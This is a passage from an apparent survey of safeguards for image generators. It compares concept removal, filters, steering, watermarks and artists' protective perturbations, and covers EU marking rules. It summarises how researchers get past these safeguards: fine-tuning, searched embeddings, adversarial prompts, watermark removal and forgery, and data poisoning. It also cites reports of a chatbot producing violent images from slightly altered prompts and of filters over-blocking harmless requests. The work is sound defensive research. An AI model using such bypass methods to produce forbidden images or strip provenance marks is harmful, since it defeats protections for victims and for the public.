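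Each run took less than seven minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed only the run for the cassette player, but training was about as long for the other objects. The original model drew a recognisable cassette player in only 6.75 per cent of pictures.

They conclude that removal suppresses a concept and leaves the underlying ability largely intact. Recovering a concept by training on pictures is weak evidence for this, because such training can also teach a model something new. Creţu and colleagues used it to teach Stable Diffusion a Pokémon character that the model could not have seen before. For artistic styles, similarity to the style's description averaged 0.67 after removal with ESD and training on pictures, three times the original model's 0.22, so the model had probably learned from the new pictures rather than just remembered the style. The distinction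 hardly matters to an operator worried about misuse, because the model can produce the forbidden pictures again in either case.

### Inputs other than text

Besides typing prompts, many people now upload a picture to edit or use a learned embedding, a set of numbers that is computed from example pictures and stands in for a word. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concept removal still works with these inputs. It covered three removal methods and ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. One of the methods, Receler, adds small layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them to resist adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the removed concept.

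| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned with the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned with the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from a picture, worked out with the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from a picture, worked out with the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

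Receler's training against adversarial prompts protected it from them and, to some extent, from learned embeddings. The training gave almost no protection against latents computed from an image, though those tests used a blank prompt, which is the hardest case for the defence.

Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods break the link between text and image without fully removing the concept. The embeddings support that interpretation better than the latents do, because a latent computed from a photograph of an aeroplane already contains much of the photograph. Even a model from which the concept had been fully removed might be able to reconstruct it. The result is still a serious problem for image editing, because an editing service may start from this kind of latent.

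Their own remedy finds the region that belongs to the removed concept and replaces it with noise partway through generation. In the hardest test, it lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD and from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE. The remedy is a form of steering, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Damage to related concepts

A removal that resists every test could still make the model unusable if it damages too many other concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, looked for damage to concepts closely related to the removed one, where they most expected it. Their test set, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts, including pairs such as cats and tigers, Van Gogh and Cézanne, goldfish and guppies, and the sun and the moon. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt.

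| Method | Removed object | Similar objects | Removed artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE removed the least and did the least damage. Receler removed the most, but it reduced recognition of similar artists from 69.0 to 22.8 per cent. In groups such as goldfish and guppies, it reduced recognition of related concepts from 92.1 to 36.7 per cent.

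After MACE removed cats, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger. Removing koalas damaged pictures of tree kangaroos, and removing Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Even when the right subject appeared, it sometimes had misplaced limbs or was cut off at the edge. Eleven people compared pairs of pictures of concepts that had not been removed. They generally preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for quality and freedom from distortion, but their preference was weaker when they judged how well the pictures matched their labels.

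Developers can list related concepts to preserve, but doing so can weaken the removal. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the list one by one, pictures of the relatives improved, but the removed cat gradually came back. Their evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a count. Removing a concept together with its synonyms worked better than removing the concept alone, and caused fewer distortions in related pictures.

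The experiments may overstate the damage that careful developers would cause. For methods that replace the removed concept with a substitute, the researchers used a blank prompt, but Bui and colleagues found that a closely related concept causes fewer side effects. Better substitutes might help UCE and MACE in particular, but they would not obviously help Receler, whose resistance to adversarial prompts comes from its training.

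### Does removal raise the cost of misuse?

Developers can reply that removal may be worthwhile even if it isn't permanent, as long as it makes misuse slow or difficult enough that most people give up. Weng and colleagues come close to this argument when they call access to the edited model's weights "rarely realistic".

As a rough check, the table applies Creţu and colleagues' calculation to the rates that Lu and colleagues measured. Here r is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the last column gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

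| Model | r | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, plain prompt | 0.780 | 2 |
| UCE, plain prompt | 0.044 | 67 |
| UCE, searched embedding | 0.712 | 3 |
| STEREO, searched embedding | 0.063 | 47 |

At ten seconds per picture, 67 attempts take about 11 minutes and 47 take about eight, not counting the search. These are averages over ten objects, so actual times will vary widely, and attempts at a difficult object may keep failing. Still, the delay is minutes, far short of the 20 years that Creţu and colleagues suggested as a possible standard.

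For an open-weight model, the reply is weak, because fine-tuning can restore a removed object in minutes. One person with the skill to do this can share the result with people who lack it. Removal may still stop someone who uses a simple app built on the edited model and never looks for another version.

The reply is stronger for a hosted model whose users can enter only text. They cannot fine-tune the model or insert an embedding, and the operator can notice someone making 67 attempts at the same forbidden picture. The choice of method matters, because Receler held the rate to about 15 per cent with both plain and adversarial prompts, while ESD's rate more than doubled under the same attack. If the service also edits uploaded pictures, the figures for latents matter too, and they are poor for all three methods.

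Concept removal can also help people who are not trying to misuse the model. They will not search for embeddings that recover a removed concept, so results with plain prompts matter more for them than recovery under attack. They are also affected when removal damages related concepts.

### Reliance on Stable Diffusion 1.4

All five studies mainly use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using one model makes removal methods easier to compare, but the studies don't independently confirm that the results hold for image generators in general. The newest designs lack the separate cross-attention layers that UCE and ESD-x edit.

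The one exception is a small pilot by Shi and colleagues, which used a version of FLUX, a different removal method and a single breed of dog. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures after the targeted intervention and in 8 of 48 after the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results differ considerably even on the same model. With plain prompts, UCE left the removed object recognisable in 4.4 per cent of pictures in tests by Lu and colleagues, 11.2 per cent in those by Liu and Zhang, 18.5 per cent in those by Weng and colleagues and 41.8 per cent in those by Amara and colleagues. The studies used different prompts, detectors and settings, and mostly different objects, although the first two shared nine of their ten objects. A developer cannot expect a failure rate from any of these studies to hold for another model.

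Most of the evidence also concerns the removal of objects, because classifiers recognise them easily. Lu and colleagues, Liu and Zhang, and Weng and colleagues did not test nudity, the concept that developers of public image generators have most reason to remove. Shi and colleagues did, and they recovered it from all five edited models they could test.

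## Marking generated images and protecting originals

Filters, steering and concept removal try to stop a generator from making harmful pictures. Other defences work on the image files. Companies can counter deception by marking generated pictures so that people can find out where they came from. Artists can counter unauthorised use by altering their pictures before publishing them, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. Neither measure undoes the harm of an intimate image that everyone knows is fake.

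### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021. Its records, publicly called Content Credentials, are normally stored inside the image file. A record can list the tool that made the picture, when it was made and any later edits, and can use a standard code to identify pictures made by a trained model. It also contains a hash of the image data.

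The company behind the software or camera usually signs the record with a private key. OpenAI, for example, began signing DALL-E 3 pictures in 2024. If a newspaper crops a signed picture, its software can add a second signed record that refers to the first.

To check a picture, a viewer opens it in a compatible app or uploads it to a checking website. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one, so it detects a change to even one pixel if no new record was added. It then verifies the signature with the signer's public key and checks whether a trusted authority issued the signer's certificate.

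A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the record is true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken.

Signed metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot does not keep it, and many platforms discard it when they process an upload. Its absence does not show whether a picture is real or fake, because most genuine photographs have no signed metadata either. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that the footage was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description.

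### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. Developers typically train two networks together, one to add a faint pattern that encodes a string of bits and the other to read the bits back. Between these two steps, the training software crops, compresses and recolours the picture, so the networks learn a pattern that withstands ordinary handling. Training penalises both misread bits and visible changes made by the watermark.

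In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built the mark into the generator by fine-tuning the decoder that turns the latent into pixels, so that every picture it produces carries the same 48-bit mark. They reported still identifying more than 90 per cent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many bits must match. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a coin toss, the chance that at least 40 of the 48 match is

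Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸ for k from 40 to 48

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. This is 465,174,935 divided by about 281 trillion, or 0.00000165, which is about two in a million.

That may still be too many for a large service. Among 4 billion unmarked pictures, as many as OpenAI's users generate in a week, the detector would wrongly flag about 6,600. Requiring 44 matching bits would cut this to about three, but the detector would then miss more damaged marks. If compression has a 10 per cent chance of flipping each bit of a mark, the detector recognises 95 per cent of marked pictures when it requires 40 matching bits, but only 47 per cent when it requires 44.

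The calculation assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A trained network does not guarantee this, so developers also need to test the detector on many real photographs. Checking for more marks also raises the chance of a false match. If a company gives each of 1,000 customers a different mark and compares every picture with all of them, the chance at a threshold of 40 rises to about one in 600.

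### SynthID and tests of durability

Google's watermark, SynthID, is one of the most widely used. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The software adds the mark after generation, so it doesn't depend on the generator's design. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether it carries a SynthID mark. If the answer is no, the picture may still have come from a generator that uses another mark or none.

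Platforms combine several signals to identify AI-generated content. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that Meta labels pictures on Facebook and Instagram when it detects industry-standard signals or when users disclose that they used AI. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos using disclosures, detection software, Content Credentials and watermarks. That figure does not show what share of generated videos TikTok missed or how many tags were wrong.

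Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed the watermarks from 95.7 per cent of the test pictures with little loss of quality. Kassis and Hengartner (2024) attacked seven published watermarking methods in *UnMarker*, and none kept a detection rate above 43 per cent. They also reported success against Google's SynthID, a claim Google disputed.

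Researchers have also forged marks, causing some detectors to attribute a picture to a generator that didn't make it. Someone could use a forged mark to dismiss a genuine photograph as fake, so a match is weaker evidence when somebody has a motive to forge the mark.

Users of an open-weight model can remove separate marking code, just as they can remove a filter. A mark built into the weights, as in Stable Signature, is harder to remove, but altering the weights may disable it. Marks therefore identify pictures from companies and users who cooperate, and many people who want to deceive others will not cooperate.

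### Detectors that work without a mark

Some detectors look for traces that generators leave unintentionally, such as unusual patterns in neighbouring pixels. Developers train these detectors on real and generated pictures, and the detectors tend to do worse on pictures unlike those in the training set.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, collected generated pictures that people had mistaken for photographs. Nearly all of the nine existing detectors they tested classified most of these pictures as real. Their own detector did better, but was right about only 66 per cent of the whole test set. A program that called every picture real would have scored 57 per cent, because that share of the set consisted of real photographs.

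*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Open image detectors had an area under the curve, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures, 45 per cent lower than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

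How well a detector recognises a generated picture can depend on the picture's subject as well as on the generator. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran detectors on the generated pictures that their eight judges had rated for harm. The original detectors had been trained on pictures of everyday scenes. The researchers also tested versions of three detectors trained further on social media pictures, some of them explicit. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each detector assigned to a picture being generated. All the pictures were generated, so higher is better.

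| Detector | Original, safe pictures | Original, extreme pictures | Retrained, safe pictures | Retrained, extreme pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 87.6 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| RINE | 57.5 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 88.9 |
| NPR | 34.4 | 24.4 | 60.0 | 73.1 |

The original detectors were less confident about extreme pictures than safe ones, and training on a broader range of data reversed this. Giakoumoglou and colleagues reasonably conclude that detectors need more varied training data. However, these figures measure confidence rather than accuracy, and the test contained no real photographs. The retrained detectors may have partly learned to associate explicit content with generators, in which case they would also flag real explicit photographs as generated. For police trying to identify real victims of abuse, that mistake could be worse than missing a fake.

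The evidence does not support relying on detectors alone. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice on marking treats them as not yet reliable enough. A detector can still give an investigator a reason to look more closely at an unmarked picture.

### Altering originals to protect them

An artist can't control whether a stranger fine-tunes a model on her paintings, but she can alter the copies she puts online. Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) at the University of Chicago introduced in a paper of the same name, makes small changes to a picture that mislead a model about its style. It first produces a version of the painting in a very different style. It then looks for a change d that makes this quantity small:

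‖F(x + d) − F(y)‖²

Here x is the original painting, y is the version in the other style, and F is an image encoder, which turns a picture into the features that a generator learns from. A limit on visible change keeps d faint. To a person, a charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal, but its features might resemble those of an abstract oil painting. A model fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style.

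The researchers asked more than 1,000 artists to judge the results. Glaze disrupted imitation in over 92 per cent of cases under normal conditions and in over 85 per cent when the imitator used the countermeasures the researchers tested.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, deliberately poisons training data. For instance, it alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat. If enough altered pictures enter the training data, the model starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, and that the effect spread to related concepts. Nightshade is meant to make training on pictures without permission costly for companies, so it depends on many artists using it and does little to protect any one artist's style.

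Later research found that the protection does not last. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools against imitators who used ready-made software and little effort. People who compared the imitations found that none of the tools reliably prevented convincing ones. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could largely undo the changes.

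Timing favours the imitator, because an artist has to choose her protection when she publishes and cannot update copies that others have already saved, while an imitator can wait for a better method of defeating it. Glaze's developers have released new versions and acknowledge that it may not withstand future methods. It may still deter imitators who don't bother with countermeasures. Detection could even help some artists who want their work kept out of training data, if a company that recognises altered pictures excludes them instead of removing the alterations.

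### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking a legal duty. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from labelling, which adds a notice that people can see. Providers, the companies that supply generators, must mark their output. Deployers, meaning businesses and other professional users, must label deepfakes and some generated text on matters of public interest. People who use a generator for purely personal purposes do not have to label anything.

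Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. That period has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The amendments did not delay the labelling of deepfakes, and nobody has to go back and mark pictures made before August. Hamit reports fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

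Exceptions to the duty include tools that only assist with standard editing, such as minor cropping, according to the Polish article *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026). The article also explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, it must be possible to detect that the content is synthetic, so a mark alone is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

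A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply. Garina notes that no single marking technique currently meets the law's four requirements, which are that a solution be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Signatories therefore combine techniques. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes the main measures:

- Providers attach signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Keeping a register of generated content is optional.
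- They do not deliberately remove existing marks from pictures that users upload for editing, as far as this is technically feasible.
- They offer the public a free way to detect their marks.
- By 2 February 2027, they make their detection tools work together, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each company's tool in turn.

The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC considers C2PA the only one that fits its description.

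By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, 103 of them the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. SpaceX, Midjourney and Stability AI had not signed. Not signing is legal, but the Commission explains that providers who don't sign must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

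Platforms are a weak point in these rules. Even if a provider signs every picture correctly, the public may never see the record if a social network strips the metadata from uploads. Garina reports that the draft guidelines generally did not treat a company that only hosts other people's content as a deployer. Stripping the metadata would therefore not usually breach Article 50, although the EU's Digital Services Act places separate duties on the largest platforms.

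## How the defences fit together

The table compares concept removal with the other defences described so far. The last column shows whether a defence still works in a downloaded copy of the model.

| Defence | Stage | Harms it addresses | Access needed | Cost | Main side effects | Survives release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering originals | Before training | Imitation of an artist's style | The artist's own files | Work on every picture | Faint visible changes | Yes, but imitators can often undo it |
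| Filtering training data | Training data | Sexual content, CSAM, near copies | The training set | A new training run if the model already exists | Loss of harmless things that appear in the same pictures | Until someone fine-tunes the model |
| Concept removal | Weights | Named objects, people and styles; nudity | The weights | From under a minute to thousands of training steps, once | Damage to related concepts | Until someone fine-tunes the model or, for many methods, searches for an input that restores the concept |
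| Preference training | Weights | Sexual and violent content in general | The weights and pairs of pictures | One training run | Some loss of quality | Until someone fine-tunes the model |
| Refusal by a chat model | Before generation | Requests that look harmful in context | The chat model | Little beyond the chat itself | Refusal of permitted requests | No |
| Prompt filter | Prompt | Harm visible in the wording | The service's code | One check per request | Blocking of harmless requests | No |
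| Steering | Generation steps | Sexual, violent and similar content | The generation code | Extra work for every picture | Changes to harmless parts of a picture | No |
| Image filter | Finished image | Visible nudity and gore | The service's code | One check per picture | Blocking of harmless pictures | No |
| Provenance mark | Publication | Deception | The generation code or the decoder | Small | Forged marks can discredit real photographs | Only if built into the weights, and then weakly |

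Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of suppressing a concept in *A Survey on Risks and Governance of Content Generated by Visual Generation*. They consider fine-tuning the most thorough, but warn that it needs the most computation and can make a model forget other things. Editing the weights directly takes seconds but works less well when the unwanted concept overlaps with ones worth keeping. Steering is the easiest to deploy, but it slows generation and is easier to get around. They rate ESD, which they class as fine-tuning, too highly, since Liu and Zhang took only minutes to restore the objects it had removed.

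### One set of prompts for many defences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested generators, removal methods, steering, filters and attacks on the same collection of prompts. They based its categories on the policies of seven companies and image services:

- Pornography: explicit and borderline.
- Violence: weapons and conflict, and blood.
- Disturbing content: terrifying images, and others such as decay or infestation.
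- Illegal activities: theft and robbery, drug crimes, illegal trade, and other offences.
- Copyright infringement: logos and cartoon characters.
- Political sensitivity: political figures and political metaphors.

Some of these categories are very broad. Any picture of a political leader counts as risky, even an ordinary portrait, so a high score in that category does not measure deception.

Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them more clearly. They dropped near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which left 6,432. For each remaining prompt, people wrote down what made the resulting pictures risky. A vision-language model then used that description to check whether new pictures contained the same thing. The researchers report 91.8 per cent accuracy on risky pictures. The check would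 miss a picture that was harmful in some other way.

Their main measure, the risk ratio, is higher than an unsafe rate would be because they generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt if either was risky. If every picture carried the same independent risk, a risk ratio of 79 per cent would correspond to an unsafe rate of about 54 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.79). The unsafe rate would be higher if some prompts nearly always produced risky pictures and others rarely did.

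The table gives risk ratios in per cent for the eight generators, all open-weight. It shows one subcategory from each category and the average over all 14.

| Generator | Explicit pornography | Blood | Terrifying content | Drug crimes | Cartoon characters | Political figures | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6 | 67.6 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
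| PixArt-alpha | 20.8 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 77.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.7 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 82.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 95.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| CogView4 | 76.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 85.2 | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 98.7 | 90.3 | 96.5 | 92.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 97.4 | 87.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 88.8 |
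| HiDream | 78.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 99.4 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 90.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are riskier, probably because they follow complicated prompts better. Prompt selection exaggerates this for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, since a prompt was kept only if it worked on them. But CogView4, Janus-Pro and HiDream were not used to select prompts, and they also scored well above Stable Diffusion 1.4. PixArt-alpha's low figure for explicit pornography suggests that its developers suppressed nudity, but this did not carry over to other risks.

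### Which defence leads on which risk

All nine defences ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and covered eight of the 14 subcategories. The researchers set up each defence once for pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities together, once for cartoon characters and once for political figures. The table gives risk ratios in per cent, with the best result in each column in bold. A dash means training broke the model. The distance column, which covers only the first setup, gives the Fréchet inception distance between the defended and original models' pictures for 3,000 ordinary prompts. A lower distance is better.

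| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Distance | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | – | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Negative prompt | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 56.7 | 66.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 14.9 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
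| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 16.6 | 54.5 | 23.9 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 23.1 | – | – |
| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 21.8 | 85.4 | 20.1 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 15.8 | – | – |
| MACE | 19.0 | **1.1** | **9.6** | **15.3** | 36.5 | 28.1 | **0.5** |
| TRCE | **3.2** | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | **12.1** | **15.7** | 5.9 |

The first three methods steer generation. A negative prompt is the simplest, because it only replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with unwanted words. UCE, RECE and SPEED edit the weights directly, and the last three fine-tune the model. TRCE changes both how the model interprets the prompt and how it denoises the image.

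MACE suppressed four of the six risks best but changed ordinary pictures the most. In the first setup, the score for how well pictures match their captions fell from 30.97 to 25.08 with MACE, but only to 30.48 with TRCE. On these figures, a developer worried mainly about nudity would do better with TRCE. However, four of the six people who wrote *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also worked on TRCE, so an independent test would be useful. Zhang and colleagues recommend SPEED for political figures because it preserves the model's other abilities, but their results favour TRCE. TRCE let through far fewer pictures of politicians and preserved ordinary pictures about as well as SPEED did.

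Steering did surprisingly badly on pornography, given how much it reduced nudity on I2P. The pornography prompts are much more explicit than those in I2P, and each method had to suppress several kinds of harm at once, which Xiang and colleagues found can weaken steering. The results for cartoon characters may also understate what removal can do. Each method received 50 keywords, while the researchers' filter listed 198 character names, so many characters may not have been on the list for removal.

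### Four filters and five attacks

The next table shows what Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced with different filters switched on, given as risk ratios in per cent. The keyword filter and the text classifier check prompts, while the nudity classifier and Q16, an older detector of offensive pictures, check finished images. The fifth option combines all four.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Blood | Logos | Political figures | Average of 14 |
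|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Keywords | 2.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Text classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 62.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| Nudity classifier | 17.2 | 67.0 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
| Q16 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 17.0 for the text classifier, but its 14 results average 24.7.)

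The keyword filter has an unfair advantage because the researchers took its keywords from the prompts they then tested it on. The list also includes "bag", "cash", "store" and "power", so in ordinary use the filter would block many harmless requests. The tests cannot measure this because every prompt in the collection is risky. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard inside the generator, notes that most such collections have no harmless prompts. It adds that they record how often a risk appears but not how severe it is, so a faintly suggestive picture can count as much as an explicit one.

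Two of the five attacks replaced telling words with strings that mean nothing to a person, and the other three used a language model to rephrase the request in ordinary language. One of the word-replacing attacks often got past the keyword filter, but the text classifier usually caught it. Rephrased requests got past the text classifier more often. All five attacks were more successful against the image filters than against the prompt filters. Combining the four filters helped, though some attacks still succeeded.

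### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a service has three checks and each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If the same requests fool all three checks, 10 per cent get through, and the second and third checks stop nothing more. Most real systems fall in between. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses 80 per cent of what is left, 4 per cent get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04).

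Even a 0.1 per cent success rate per attempt may be too high if somebody keeps trying. If attempts are independent, a thousand of them give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. At a 4 per cent success rate, 25 attempts give about the same chance, and at 10 per cent, ten do. Suspending accounts after a few blocked requests can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another similar filter.

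The results for political figures show how much the filters' misses can overlap. The four filters missed 19.5, 33.6, 99.8 and 82.8 per cent of what the model produced without a filter. If these misses were independent, the combined risk ratio would be about 4.9 per cent. It was 17.7 per cent, almost the same as with the keyword filter alone.

Shared training data is one reason for such overlap. If two classifiers learn from web pictures in which a certain hate symbol is rare, or from labels that treat it as harmless, both will tend to let it through. Shared components can have the same effect. The text classifier in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses CLIP's text encoder and the nudity classifier uses CLIP's image features, so if CLIP places a harmful picture and its description close to harmless ones, both filters can make the same mistake. The two image filters may also miss political figures simply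 because nobody designed them to look for politicians. The study did not vary the training data, so it cannot separate these causes.

Checks are less likely to miss the same harmful requests when they use different information. An account's history, for example, can reveal a pattern that no single prompt shows. Concept removal, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise a request as harmful. If the edited model can no longer generate nudity, a prompt that gets past the filter still won't produce a nude picture. But if removal has only weakened the model's link with the word "nude", the same unusual wording may get past both defences.

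Extra checks also add false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent, of them.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5 describes safeguards at nearly every stage. Classifiers reduce harmful material in the training data, including sexual content involving minors, and other filters reduce personal information. The refusals and filters described earlier come next. Finished pictures carry C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI also blocks pictures that could help someone make biological weapons, although the model did not exceed OpenAI's threshold for that risk in testing. The card does not mention concept removal.

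In OpenAI's own tests, the two versions of the model showed harmful pictures for 0.52 and 1.04 per cent of the sexual prompts, but for 2.86 and 3.27 per cent of the prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. The same reasoning model checks the generator's inputs and outputs, so a gap in how it applies a policy could weaken both checks.

Google DeepMind says it filters and labels the training data for Nano Banana 2, a hosted generator also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It says it also tests the model for child safety and for how it represents people, and marks every picture with SynthID. Its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, adds that internal safety teams took part in development and that red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) informed decisions. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an older generator, gives more detail about the data. Google removed unsafe, violent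 and AI-generated pictures, gave near-duplicates less weight, and filtered out captions that were unsafe or contained personal information.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an old but well-documented open-weight generator, and Stability AI's main stated safeguard for it in 2022 was filtered training data. Zhang and colleagues infer from Stable Diffusion 3's pictures that the developers also trained that model to avoid explicit content. It still produced such content for 83.4 per cent of the study's explicit prompts.

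Independent tests of the hosted systems are less reassuring than the companies' accounts. UniSAFE found high unsafe rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but both systems are older than the ones described here. *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, a preprint, reports frequent unsafe output but covers only eight cases and 21 pictures, too few for a useful rate. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* summarises a BBC report in which researchers slightly altered harmless prompts and got graphic violence and sexualised pictures from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.4. These results show that failures occurred, but they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1 or 2 per cent because the prompts and definitions of harm differ.

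### An artist's style in an open-weight model

A painter might ask a developer to stop an open-weight model from imitating her. Before releasing the model, the developer can use UCE or ESD-x to break the link between her name and her style, which takes far less computation than training a new model without her paintings. A filter on her name would be even easier to add, but users could switch it off.

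After a developer removes an artist's style from a model, people who download the model can no longer get that style by typing her name. An imitator can still fine-tune the model on a few of her paintings, and neither filtering the training data nor Glaze would reliably prevent this. The developer also has to check that the model can still reproduce similar painters' styles as well as before.

### Intimate edits on a hosted service

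When a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a hosted service and asks for a picture of her undressed, the first defences are refusals, filters and account bans, because they use information about the request that an edited model lacks.

Removing nudity from the model would add a safeguard when all the checks fail. For illustration, if the checks let through 1 per cent of requests for nudity and removal stopped 80 per cent of those, 0.2 per cent would succeed. But removal has worked poorly when the model starts from a picture, as it does here. OpenAI also describes GPT-4o's image generation as built into the chat model, so results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to it.

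Removing nudity would also have missed many of Grok's pictures, because they showed women in bikinis. Removing swimwear as well would affect shops that sell it. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the image filter blocks entire categories of clothing and forces businesses back to expensive photo shoots. This is one customer's account, but it illustrates how legitimate businesses can be affected when filters block images based on clothing rather than consent.

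### Stereotyped pictures of professions

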